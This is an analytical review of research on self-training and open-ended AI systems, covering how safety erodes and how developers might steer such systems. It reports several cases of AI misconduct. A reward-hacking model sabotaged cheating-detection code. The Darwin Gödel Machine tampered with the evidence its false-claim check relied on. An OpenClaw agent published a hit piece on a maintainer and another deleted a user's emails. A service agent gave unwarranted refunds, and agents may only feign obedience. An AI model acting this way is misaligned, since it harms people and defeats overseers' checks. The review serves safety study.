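R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in August 2025, trains two separate copies of a model on mathematics problems. One copy writes the problems, and it gets the highest reward when the answers from the other copy, the solver, are evenly divided. The solver's most common answer is then treated as correct when rewarding it. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these majority answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%. The solver's reward therefore became less accurate, although its test scores improved.

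Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, went further by having the model write entire training environments. A single model acts as both designer and agent. The designer writes a program that presents a situation, responds to each of the agent's actions and calculates the reward. It also writes a hint. The agent attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is the difference:

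designer's reward = average score with the hint − average score without it.

If the agent scores 0.7 with the hint and 0.2 without it, the designer's reward is the difference, 0.5. Impossible and trivial environments earn the designer nothing because the hint doesn't improve the agent's score. Liu and colleagues present this as an easily computed estimate of regret that avoids calculating the best possible score.

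The model with 30 billion weights scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight tests than one trained in the best fixed set of environments. It gained 13.9 points on a test of using software tools. The designer worked much better when it received human text sampled from a pretraining collection, because a model without outside material has trouble setting problems beyond its own knowledge.

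The designer now writes the reward as well as the task, which weakens one of the developers' main means of control. The difference between the agent's scores with and without a hint measures whether the hint helps, but it doesn't measure whether the environment rewards something worth learning. If a hint revealed a flaw in the checking code, the agent would score well with the hint and badly without it. The designer would then receive a high reward for an environment that teaches cheating. Liu and colleagues include measures against reward hacking in their training recipe. The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for regret assumes a correct reward, which is harder to ensure when the learner writes it.

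*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments relevant to what developers can still influence. In the first, several recent models each wrote 1,000 tasks without seeing any examples. They wrote noticeably different kinds of task, which suggests that a model's earlier training shapes the curriculum it would set itself. The second experiment found that examples change that curriculum. On a scale that estimates how many distinct kinds of task a set contains, the most varied model scored 12 without examples, while the most effective way of using 175 existing instructions as examples scored 29. The examples also made the new tasks more likely to cover the same subjects. Developers can therefore use a small, carefully chosen set of examples to influence a much larger body of self-generated training tasks.

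The other experiment tested language models as judges, which self-training needs for tasks, such as essay writing, that no program can check. Yu and colleagues collected 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge about which answer was better. Without written criteria, the models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, about what guessing would achieve. With criteria, it ranged from 64% to 84%. Honesty and kindness also lack an automatic checker, so a model trained to improve them by its own judgement could learn only to sound honest and kind. Written criteria reduce that risk, and people can write them without supplying examples.

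### Safety scores before and after self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the published Absolute Zero models with the models they started from on four tests. Three consist of harmful requests and measure how often a model answers safely. The fourth asks for malicious software and measures how often the model refuses.

| Starting model | HarmBench, safe answers | HEx-PHI, safe answers | SALAD-Bench, safe answers | Malicious software, refusals |
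|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Every score fell, and when Shao and colleagues repeated the training themselves and tested the models every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. The problems the models wrote for themselves contained nothing openly harmful, so a filter for harmful content would not have removed any of them.

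Refusals to write malicious software dropped the most, and this test was the closest to what the models had practised. Over hundreds of steps, training rewarded the models for producing working code and never for declining to, which would explain the drop well. If so, self-set tasks are not the essential cause, and a model trained by RL on problems chosen by people might lose its refusals just as fast. Comparing one model before and after training can't show whether the rewards or the self-set tasks caused the drop.

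The researchers saw a similar change in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by generating tasks of increasing difficulty from its own failures. After this training, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of test scenarios, up from 39.5%. On fraudulent websites, the rate rose from 18% to 71%. It fell only in tests involving reCAPTCHA, which websites use to block automated visitors. When asked to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, the original agent refused, but the trained one opened the editing software and started work.

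### Agents that change without new weights

An agent can also change its behaviour by rewriting the text and code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent that summarizes its past work into strategies and consults them later. Before it had any memories, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious software. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

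In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 conversations. Its behaviour was stable for the first 50, but it then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the episode. By the 60th conversation it had begun offering refunds to customers who had no claim to them. Good ratings had been a reasonable sign of good service until the agent found an easier way to get them. A single stored success was enough to make refunds a proxy goal.

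In a third system, an automatic search rearranged the steps in which a language model writes code and kept the arrangement that performed best on a programming test. The chosen arrangement, which generated three solutions independently and combined them, looked harmless. But the rate at which the system refused requests for malicious software fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured the most detailed solution, and refusals contain very little detail. The search had scored only programming performance, much as Ofria's first safeguard in Avida had measured replication only in a separate test.

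Changes to an agent's memories or code are much easier to undo than changes to its weights. A developer can read the memories and delete the episode about the refund, or restore last week's version of the code. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent log of such changes and testing each new version before deploying it.

### Whether a closed society of agents must become unsafe

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of decline is unavoidable. It claims that no society of AI agents can keep improving itself, remain cut off from human input and stay safe at the same time.

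They represent human safety standards as π*, a probability distribution over all possible texts, and write Θₜ for the weights of all the agents after round t. In a closed society, each round depends only on the weights from the round before, so no new information about π* can enter. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ),

where I measures how much the weights reveal about human standards.

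The inequality rules out an increase but doesn't imply a decrease, since the two sides can stay equal indefinitely. Information about safety is also different from safe behaviour, because a model that always did the opposite of what people wanted would reveal as much about their wishes as one that always complied.

The predicted decline comes from a second part of the argument, which is about sampling. If a safe behaviour has probability q in the agents' output, the probability that a training sample of N texts doesn't include it is (1 − q)^N. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 texts will be absent from about 90% of samples of 1,000 texts, but from almost no samples of 100,000. Wang and colleagues then assume that when a sample contains neither the behaviour nor anything similar, training makes the behaviour rarer by a fixed fraction on average. If that fraction were 10%, a behaviour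 missing from 20 samples in a row would fall to about 12% of its original frequency.

The conclusion depends on this assumption, which the argument doesn't prove. When a single model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own text, its first small update is zero on average, because the errors in different samples cancel out. Rare behaviours can still disappear by chance and then seldom return, so some erosion is plausible. But the theory describes agents that imitate their own output, whereas Absolute Zero and its successors learn by RL, where the reward gives training a direction.

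A closed society could also protect itself better than the argument implies. One remedy Wang and colleagues suggest is to compare the agents regularly with the original model and restore an earlier version if they have drifted too far. A stored copy of the original brings in no new human information, so the society would still count as closed if the copy were part of its state, but its drift would be limited.

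The experiments in the same paper are more informative than the proof. Wang and colleagues ran two self-improving systems based on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner and a solver trained each other by RL. In the other, agents stored summaries of their conversations. Both systems became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and less accurate on a test of common misconceptions. In the RL system, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The memory system resisted attacks for longer but lost accuracy faster.

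These results agree with those of Shao and colleagues, who used a different model and different training methods, so it is more credible that the tendency is general. Both systems were closed, so the results don't establish that isolation is the cause. A third system that received a little human data each round would test whether it is.

### When learned cheating spreads

It is hard for a model to fake a program's output when a Python interpreter runs the program, but many other automatic checks have flaws. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studies what else a model learns when RL rewards it for exploiting such flaws.

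The researchers took a pretrained model and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit before it can report a failure. They then trained it by RL in programming environments that Anthropic had used for real models and knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming checks. It reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with people who described malicious plans. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

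Ordinary chat-style safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it used tools. In later work on Claude's constitution, Anthropic found a similar gap between chat and tool use.

Another remedy changed only the instructions during RL, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, for example because it would help the researchers understand the environments. The model cheated as much as before, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The persona account predicts this, because cheating with permission is a sign of obedience rather than dishonesty, as was writing insecure code when users asked for it.

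The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked environments where cheating was possible, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the problem would arise unprompted. It does show how a single mistake in self-directed training could do disproportionate damage. A model that writes thousands of its own environments will probably write some with flawed checks, and people may review few of them. Changing the instructions is easy, but a developer has to anticipate that cheating may occur. Even with the changed instructions, the model still learns to cheat, which is a serious defect in a system meant to do useful work.

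### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Self-generated data can also affect a model's values in ways that no reader of the data would notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the trained copy chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

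The same happened with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, even though the researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for control models.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models. A simplified calculation shows why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change Δ. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output on the training examples. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by JΔ. One step of training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

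Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any examples moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it where it is. This is true even when the examples are about numbers and the change in weights concerns owls. The calculation applies only if the two models start from the same weights.

Self-training nearly always satisfies this condition, because the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it are copies or close relatives. If one version acquires a bad trait, its successors may inherit it through data that passes every filter. Good traits should spread the same way, so a well-behaved model that trains on its own output has some protection against drift. This counts against the assumption Wang and colleagues rely on, since a trait can persist even when nothing resembling it appears in the sample. The protection is probably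 weaker under RL, where the reward selects among the model's outputs and can push its weights in a different direction.

### Three reports from outside controlled comparisons

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a programming agent that edits its own code while the weights of its language model stay fixed. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of working versions, from which it builds later ones. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a standard test of repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%.

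In a separate run, the researchers used the same process to try to stop the agent from claiming it had used tools when it hadn't. They scored each version with an automatic check for these false claims. One version got a perfect score by interfering with the evidence the check relied on, which its instructions prohibited, and the false claims continued. The researchers discovered this by reading the log of code changes. Like the Avida case, this shows that such a failure can happen, but doesn't establish how often it happens or whether the agent intended to deceive anyone.

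The second report concerns OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work continuously on a user's computer. OpenClaw stores a description of the agent's character in a text file, and the standard version of that file invites the agent to revise it. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, after he rejected code the agent had submitted. The primary source is Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

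The agent's anonymous operator later released the character file, which included an instruction not to back down. It is unclear which lines the operator wrote and which the agent added, or whether the agent would have published the post without them. The case shows that an agent with an editable character can harm a real person's reputation, but it is poor evidence that self-editing caused the harm. Shao and colleagues' experiment with memories is stronger evidence on that point because they tested the same model with and without the stored text.

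The third set of reports comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Wang and colleagues describe agents that added to an invented religion called Crustafarianism, endorsed a call to throw off human control and discussed plans for destroying civilization. The researchers interpret these conversations as the decay their theory predicts in a closed society.

Moltbook is not a closed system, because people set up the agents, write their instructions and can tell them what to post. Conversations on the site also don't by themselves retrain the underlying models. Some of the examples have simpler explanations. One agent posted the same irrelevant compliment several times under a call to overthrow humanity, which looks more like a badly configured bot than a collapse of language. When another agent published what appeared to be a secret access key, those who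 replied advised replacing it immediately, but Wang and colleagues classify the exchange as collusion because the replies were also playful.

Larger collections are better evidence than selected conversations. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares several, the largest of which contain hundreds of thousands of posts from the site's first two weeks. One of them, MoltNet, by Feng and colleagues (2026), includes individual agents' histories, which researchers need to measure drift. Feng and colleagues report that agents respond strongly to social rewards and quickly adopt the habits of the communities where they post. This change in behaviour across many agents resembles the service agent's response to ratings. But observers of a public site can't see when an operator rewrites an agent's instructions or switches it to another model, so they can't attribute the change to the agents' experience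 alone.

### How much of the inherited behaviour survives

The best measurements are still those of Shao and colleagues. They suggest that short runs of self-training leave most of the inherited caution in place, but that the loss depends heavily on how close a behaviour is to the skill that earns reward. After training, the four Absolute Zero models gave 88% to 93% as many safe answers on HarmBench as before, but the two models tested on malicious software kept only 2% and 15% of their original refusals. A single figure for how much caution survives would therefore be misleading.

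Those models also started with little or none of the safety training that developers now give commercial assistants, and they answered a third of HarmBench's harmful requests unsafely from the beginning. More safety training might make good behaviour more durable, but Qwen3-8B also deteriorated, even though it had gone through post-training before Wang and colleagues used it.

Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of what people mean by values. None of these studies measured whether self-training changes how a model acts when it could deceive its developers or avoid shutdown, which Tice and colleagues influenced with their stories. Researchers could take the Tice models trained with and without the alignment stories, train each on problems it sets itself, and repeat the same questions at intervals. If the models' answers became similar, the reward would have erased the stories' influence.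 If the answers stayed different, choosing pretraining data would still be useful for controlling a model that directs its own later learning.

Byrnes expects that, over very long periods, results-based learning will dilute human influence, and runs of 200 steps or 20 rounds are too short to test that. Developers can intervene sooner, though. In one of the Absolute Zero models, a brief round of safety training after self-training raised the HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, recovering about 70% of the points lost during self-training.

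## Whether open-ended search can be steered

The Absolute Zero models lost some of their caution because they weren't rewarded for keeping it, and a developer who noticed could change the reward. Open-ended search often has no reward that describes what its designers want, so they have to influence what it produces in less direct ways. It is unclear how far they can do this without losing the inventiveness that makes the search worth running.

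### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things that can diverge in an open-ended search. The ideal objective is everything the designers hope for, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the search favours, and the agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue. For an image classifier, the explicit incentive, accuracy, is nearly the same as the ideal objective. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often only a guess about which conditions will produce something useful. Someone who hopes to evolve intelligence, for example, may favour organisms merely for surviving and reproducing. The designer is like an economic regulator, who sets rules for companies but doesn't choose their products.

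Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate why tighter rules might not help by imagining two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency assigns the research and restricts what scientists tell each other. The first society may discover and spread new weapons along the way. The second may never develop the technology, because people rarely know in advance which research will matter. For many years, AI researchers were unsure of the potential of deep neural networks, so an agency that funded only predictable work might have abandoned that research.

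Attempts to control living things have had mixed results. People released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, but the toads didn't solve it and did serious ecological damage. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". But breeders turned wolves into dogs, and others produced tame foxes within 30 generations. The breeders could look at each animal and choose the ones they wanted, whereas the people who released the toads had to predict how a whole ecosystem would respond. Similarly, it may be easier to steer an open-ended search by selecting among its products than by adjusting its starting conditions.

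Ecoffet and colleagues made few firm recommendations but proposed several experiments. One is to copy a running search, continue each copy with different random events, and measure how much the results differ. There is already partial evidence from separate runs, which converged for the Core War programs but not for the Diplomacy agent DORA, though neither experiment copied a run in progress. In another proposed experiment, a search would have to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall.

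### A formal argument that safety judgements expire

In a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the problem mathematically. They start from the definition by Hughes and colleagues, in which an open-ended system's products are both novel and learnable. Let Aₙ be the system's nth product, let Mₜ be what an observer knows after seeing the first t products, and let L be the observer's error in predicting a product. Novelty means that for any times t < s there is a later time u with

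E[L(Mₜ, Aₛ)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)],

where E is the average over chance events. Learnability means that for any t < s < u,

E[L(Mₛ, Aᵤ)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)].

An observer who stops watching will eventually predict worse, and one who keeps watching will predict better.

Sheth and colleagues then add a measure of harm, h. The observer's estimate of a product's risk is R(Mₜ, A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ], and the observer accepts the product if this is no greater than a threshold ε. A safety judgement fails to carry over to later products when

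R(Mₜ, Aₛ) ≤ ε < R(Mₜ, Aᵤ).

For example, a system that makes scientific discoveries might produce many harmless ones and then one that helps someone create a dangerous biological agent.

This inequality defines a failure without proving that one will occur. The failure is also fairly mild, because both risks depend on what the observer knows at time t, so the observer can already tell that the later product is too dangerous. The inequality doesn't cover the worse case, in which the observer expects both products to be safe and is wrong about the later one.

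The argument about alignment has the same form but replaces harm with a measure of how badly a product fits human values. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, since neither condition involves values. They argue that novelty makes harmful outcomes hard to anticipate. But people may be able to predict whether a product will be harmful even if they can't predict the product exactly. For example, people can predict that AlphaZero will play legal moves and try to win its next game without being able to predict each move.

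### Endless novelty with a fixed goal

A simple system can satisfy both conditions while its goal stays the same. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel every day to a bin at the end of a road. Each night, builders extend the road by one block and move the bin to the new end. They also put a permanent obstacle on the left or right side of the new block, chosen by coin toss. The robot always passes obstacles on the open side, and its product each day is the route it takes.

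An observer who has watched for t days knows the positions of the first t obstacles. The route on a later day n includes n − t obstacles the observer hasn't seen, and each adds one bit of uncertainty, so

L(Mₜ, Aₙ) = n − t.

An observer who stops watching on day 10 has a prediction error of 10 bits for day 20 and 20 bits for day 30, so the routes remain novel. Watching until day 15 reduces the error for day 20 to 5 bits, so the routes are also learnable. They stay novel and learnable for as long as the builders keep working, and the robot's only goal throughout is to deliver the parcel.

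The robot's routes would be just as novel and learnable if it were carrying stolen goods, or if it delivered honestly for 1,000 days and then began delivering empty boxes. Open-endedness is therefore compatible with good goals, bad goals and goals that change, so developers need separate evidence about a system's goal.

The example also casts doubt on Sheth and colleagues' claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. If the robot made two deliveries a day and the builders added two blocks before each one, new routes would appear faster and be harder to predict, but the deliveries would be just as safe. The trade-off may be common in practice, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

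The robot's goal is fixed only by assumption. A real robot would have to learn its goal, and each new block could reveal that it had learned the wrong one. Sheth and colleagues also cite cases from ordinary use, including an OpenClaw agent that lost an instruction to ask for confirmation and began deleting its user's emails. This is good evidence that long-running agents can stop following their instructions, but the cause was a lost instruction, which could also happen to an agent doing the same routine job every day.

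### Limits on where a search may go

One remedy Sheth and colleagues suggest is to keep a search close to behaviour that people already know to be safe. Suppose possible designs lie along a line, design 0 is safe, and the search may move at most one unit from a known safe design. If people check each new design and add the safe ones to the list, the search can eventually travel a long way. But if every design between 5 and 7 is dangerous, it will never reach a valuable one at 8. It may also try a dangerous design at 5.5, because being close to a safe design doesn't guarantee safety. This is a small version of the conflict that Ecoffet and colleagues describe, in which the value lost by limiting a search depends on which designs the limit puts out of reach.

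Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how much more complex each product can be than the last, so that people can keep up. Automatic monitors that need little compute could check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors. The paper presents these ideas as directions for research and doesn't test them.

### Giving a curious robot a purpose

A robot that explores out of curiosity needs guidance on what is worth learning, as well as limits on where it can go. Otherwise it may spend its time on skills nobody needs, search someone's bag, or break fragile objects while learning to handle them. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) proposes directing such exploration with a three-level hierarchy.

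| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What a designer or user wants | Fruit sorted into different containers |
| Desire | The robot's internal version of the purpose, which applies anywhere | The same idea, in a form the robot can use |
| Goal | A result that satisfies the desire in one particular place | Bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, or apples in a pot and pears on a plate |

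The robot has two kinds of desires. Its designer builds in needs, such as keeping the battery charged or not hurting people, and the robot learns missions from its user. The designer can give some needs strict priority, so that the robot pursues its mission only while it satisfies them. The robot discovers for itself which goals and skills serve its other desires.

In the formal version, a user's purpose assigns a value v(p) to each possible outcome p. The robot has its own way of representing outcomes, and a function f matches each of its representations m to one of the user's. The mission then takes its values from the purpose:

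value of m = v(f(m)).

The robot's desire matches the user's purpose only if f is right. Suppose a user who wants fruit sorted by type demonstrates with red apples in one container and green pears in another, and the robot learns to sort by colour. It will later separate red apples from green ones. This is goal misgeneralization, which Baldassarre and colleagues include in what they call the purpose–desire alignment problem. They suggest building in the desire directly, showing the robot examples in several places, or stating the purpose in ordinary language, though the robot may still interpret the words differently from the user.

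A purpose can leave a lot of room for open-ended learning and exploration. Some users want one good result, while others want a robot that can produce any result of a certain kind. For the second group, the robot's score is its average competence across all the goals that satisfy the purpose. Suppose only two arrangements of fruit satisfy it. If the robot succeeds at one 90% of the time and at the other 10% of the time, its score is 0.5, and it can raise that score by practising the second.

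Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate corrections with an imagined household robot. Its user gives it 1 point for visiting people during the day, but it also visits them at night because nothing discourages it. The user then adds a 10-point penalty for night visits and a 1-point reward for charging at night. If the robot does both in one night, it scores −9. The correction is easy to make, but the user must first notice the omission, as in the fitness assistant's two-level reward scheme.

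The paper contains definitions and this scenario but no robot experiment, and it leaves the wider problem of aligning robots with human values for later work. Part of the idea already works in simulation, where XLand's agents pursue whatever goal an operator describes to them. But those goals were exactly defined, so the agents didn't have to infer what the operator meant.

### Human interests as a filter on tasks

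*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tests a simpler way of directing exploration, which uses a language model to identify tasks that people would find interesting. An agent that picks tasks by how much it can learn from them may get stuck on trivial variations, such as slightly different arrangements of silverware. OMNI therefore weights each task by learning progress, meaning how much the agent's success rate has recently changed, and then multiplies that weight by 0.001 if the language model classifies the task as boring.

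Their main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The researchers chose 15 interesting tasks, such as collecting wood, and added 90 boring ones that repeated them, such as collecting five pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. If the agent made equal progress on all 105 possible tasks, the boring ones would take up 86% of its practice without the filter and 0.6% with it.

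Zhang and colleagues also tried the method in a realistic simulated kitchen, where the language model invented the tasks. The table shows the median of ten runs.

| How the next task was chosen | Crafter tasks learned, out of 105 | Interesting Crafter tasks, out of 15 | Kitchen tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interest | 82 | 14 | 13 |

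The agents with the filter also learned more of the boring tasks, probably because collecting one piece of wood is good practice for collecting five. The filter worked almost as well as an idealized one built for comparison. But the researchers had decided in advance that repetitive tasks were boring, so the Crafter test mainly shows that the language model labeled tasks the same way. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, so the language model may have helped there mostly by suggesting easier ones.

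Human data can still influence what these systems practise. The game-playing agent learns by RL without human examples, but a model trained on human writing selects most of what it practises. SPADE, in which a language model writes its own training environments, also worked better when the environment designer received samples of human text.

This gives developers some control over skills but not much over goals. The language model's instructions call for as many "interestingly different skills" as possible, and a model could reasonably classify lock-picking as interesting. Developers could add a sentence about harm, since they write the instructions in ordinary language. Even with that addition, the filter would determine which tasks the agent practises, and the reward for each task would still influence what the agent wants.

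The filter may also stop working if a system optimizes against it. Zhang and colleagues expect that a task generator trained to produce whatever the language model rates as interesting would eventually produce tasks that only seem interesting. They propose updating the filter with new human judgements, much as developers use people's preferences to train language models.

### When the language model also writes the world

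Crafter and the kitchen limit what an agent can encounter, just as the maze experiments limited the adversary to worlds its editing program could produce. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) loosened this limit by having a language model write each environment, including its reward, as code. In principle, such a system could create any world a computer can simulate, but the researchers restricted it to one physics simulator.

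The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have learned or failed. The language model uses a few similar tasks to propose a new one, and a second check rejects the proposal if it isn't interesting enough. A simulated robot then trains on the task, starting from the skills it learned on the most similar earlier one. For example, after learning to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the robot learned to cross a bridge with both. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the system wrote an easier one with fewer obstacles.

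In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected one. The full system produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or without the instructions about interest. It also did better on a measure of progress that counts solved tasks only if a language model rates them as interesting. The result for variety is more convincing, because the progress measure favours the full system, which uses the same kind of judgement to choose its tasks.

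In a study with 50 people, participants' judgements about whether an agent had completed its task agreed with the system's own check 72.7% of the time. This is the most important number for control because the check determines which skills enter the archive and become starting points for later ones. The language model writes the check along with the reward. Agents don't train on the check, which makes it harder for them to exploit, but if it wrongly accepts a skill, later agents may build on the mistake.

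Recent projects differ in how much of the direction people set. The language model in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* also invents practice tasks, but its instructions set a fixed aim of making an agent better at the original game, Craftax. Tasks that don't help may never be used again. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to several agents, using models that can interpret images. A fixed aim makes it easier to tell whether the curriculum is working, but it also makes the search less open-ended.

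### Environments that favour obedience

An agent's surroundings may influence its motives as well as its skills. The AI researcher Richard Ngo explored this idea in *Shaping safer goals*, a 2020 series of essays that he describes as "speculative brainstorming".

The first essay, *Multi-agent safety*, considers agents that compete for food in a rich simulated world. To get more food, the agents might learn to form alliances or develop theories about how their world works. Because they would learn these abilities mostly from competing with each other, changing the reward might have little effect on the abilities. Developers also couldn't easily penalize bad behaviour, because it is unclear what would count as good behaviour in a world whose only purpose is to teach general skills.

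Ngo mainly worries that such agents would acquire lasting motives, such as gathering resources, that later training would not remove. If developers then trained one of them to run a company, it might give up its desire for resources, or it might realize that the best way to get them is to act as a good chief executive until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second is more likely because it takes only one new inference, whereas the first requires losing a motive that training has reinforced for a very long time.

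He therefore proposes training agents to obey people from early on. Human instructions would appear inside the simulated world, with large rewards for following them and large penalties for ignoring them. Many of these instructions should conflict with the agents' existing goals. For example, an agent that hoards food might be told to burn it, so that hoarding is no longer always rewarded. Some could be instructions people would never give in real life, as long as they teach the agents to put instructions ahead of other goals.

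Ngo also suggests dividing work between two agents. A planner receives detailed instructions, while a worker shares the planner's reward but receives only short commands from it. If the instructions change during a task and each worker trains with many planners, a worker will do best by paying close attention to its commands. This setup needs much less human time, but the worker learns to obey other programs and might not obey people in the same way.

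Developers can favour cooperation through their choice of who meets whom. Suppose a cooperative agent pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, and a selfish agent gives nothing. Let r be how much more likely a cooperative agent is than a selfish one to have a cooperative partner. On average, cooperative agents do better when

r · b > c,

which biologists know as Hamilton's rule. If helping costs 1 and brings the partner 3, cooperation spreads when r is greater than a third. In nature, r depends on things like family ties, but the designer of a simulation can simply set it. The rule predicts which behaviour will spread, and an agent might cooperate because it cares about its partner or because cooperation pays.

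### Agents that only appear obedient

Readers of *Multi-agent safety* raised the same difficulty about obedience. One pointed out that agents might obey only to avoid being deleted, and stop once they left the simulation. Agents might also learn to trick each other with false orders, for example by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that ignore any order that isn't in the exact format they are used to, possibly including real orders from people.

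Another reader applied Ngo's argument about the chief executive to Ngo's own proposal. The reader argued that if agents want to survive and gather resources before they learn to follow instructions, the easiest lesson for them to learn is that following instructions helps them do both. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but replied that obedience training would start much earlier than job training, perhaps a fifth of the way through instead of at the very end, and that instructions could directly oppose the agents' existing motives.

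Opposing instructions may achieve less than he hopes. Suppose an agent loses 3 units of food if it obeys an order to burn its store and 10 units if it disobeys. An agent that values obedience will burn the food, but so will one that values only food and can foresee the penalty. The order therefore exposes only those food-hoarding agents that don't think ahead. Minimax regret training wouldn't separate the obedient agent from the one that foresees the penalty either, because both earn the full reward. The two would act differently only in a situation where disobeying left the agent with more food, and the penalties exist to prevent such situations. Developers could stage one in which the agent believes nobody is watching, but Byrnes's objection about the prisoner who waits for a riot would then apply.

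The success in breeding tame foxes is encouraging, but a fox presumably can't pretend to be tame in order to escape later. An agent that can plan might be able to, so selecting for tame behaviour may work less well on such agents than on animals.

Some experiments from 2026 are relevant to Ngo's argument about timing. Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first stage of training after a second stage, and the language models of Minder and colleagues made better moral choices when their pretraining included written principles from the start. Both results suggest that starting early helps. But when Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a model for breaking rules it had already learned, the earlier training at best slowed the shift towards breaking them. A closer test of Ngo's proposal would give some small agents conflicting orders from the start of training and others only near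 the end, then remove the penalty for disobedience and count how many in each group still obey.
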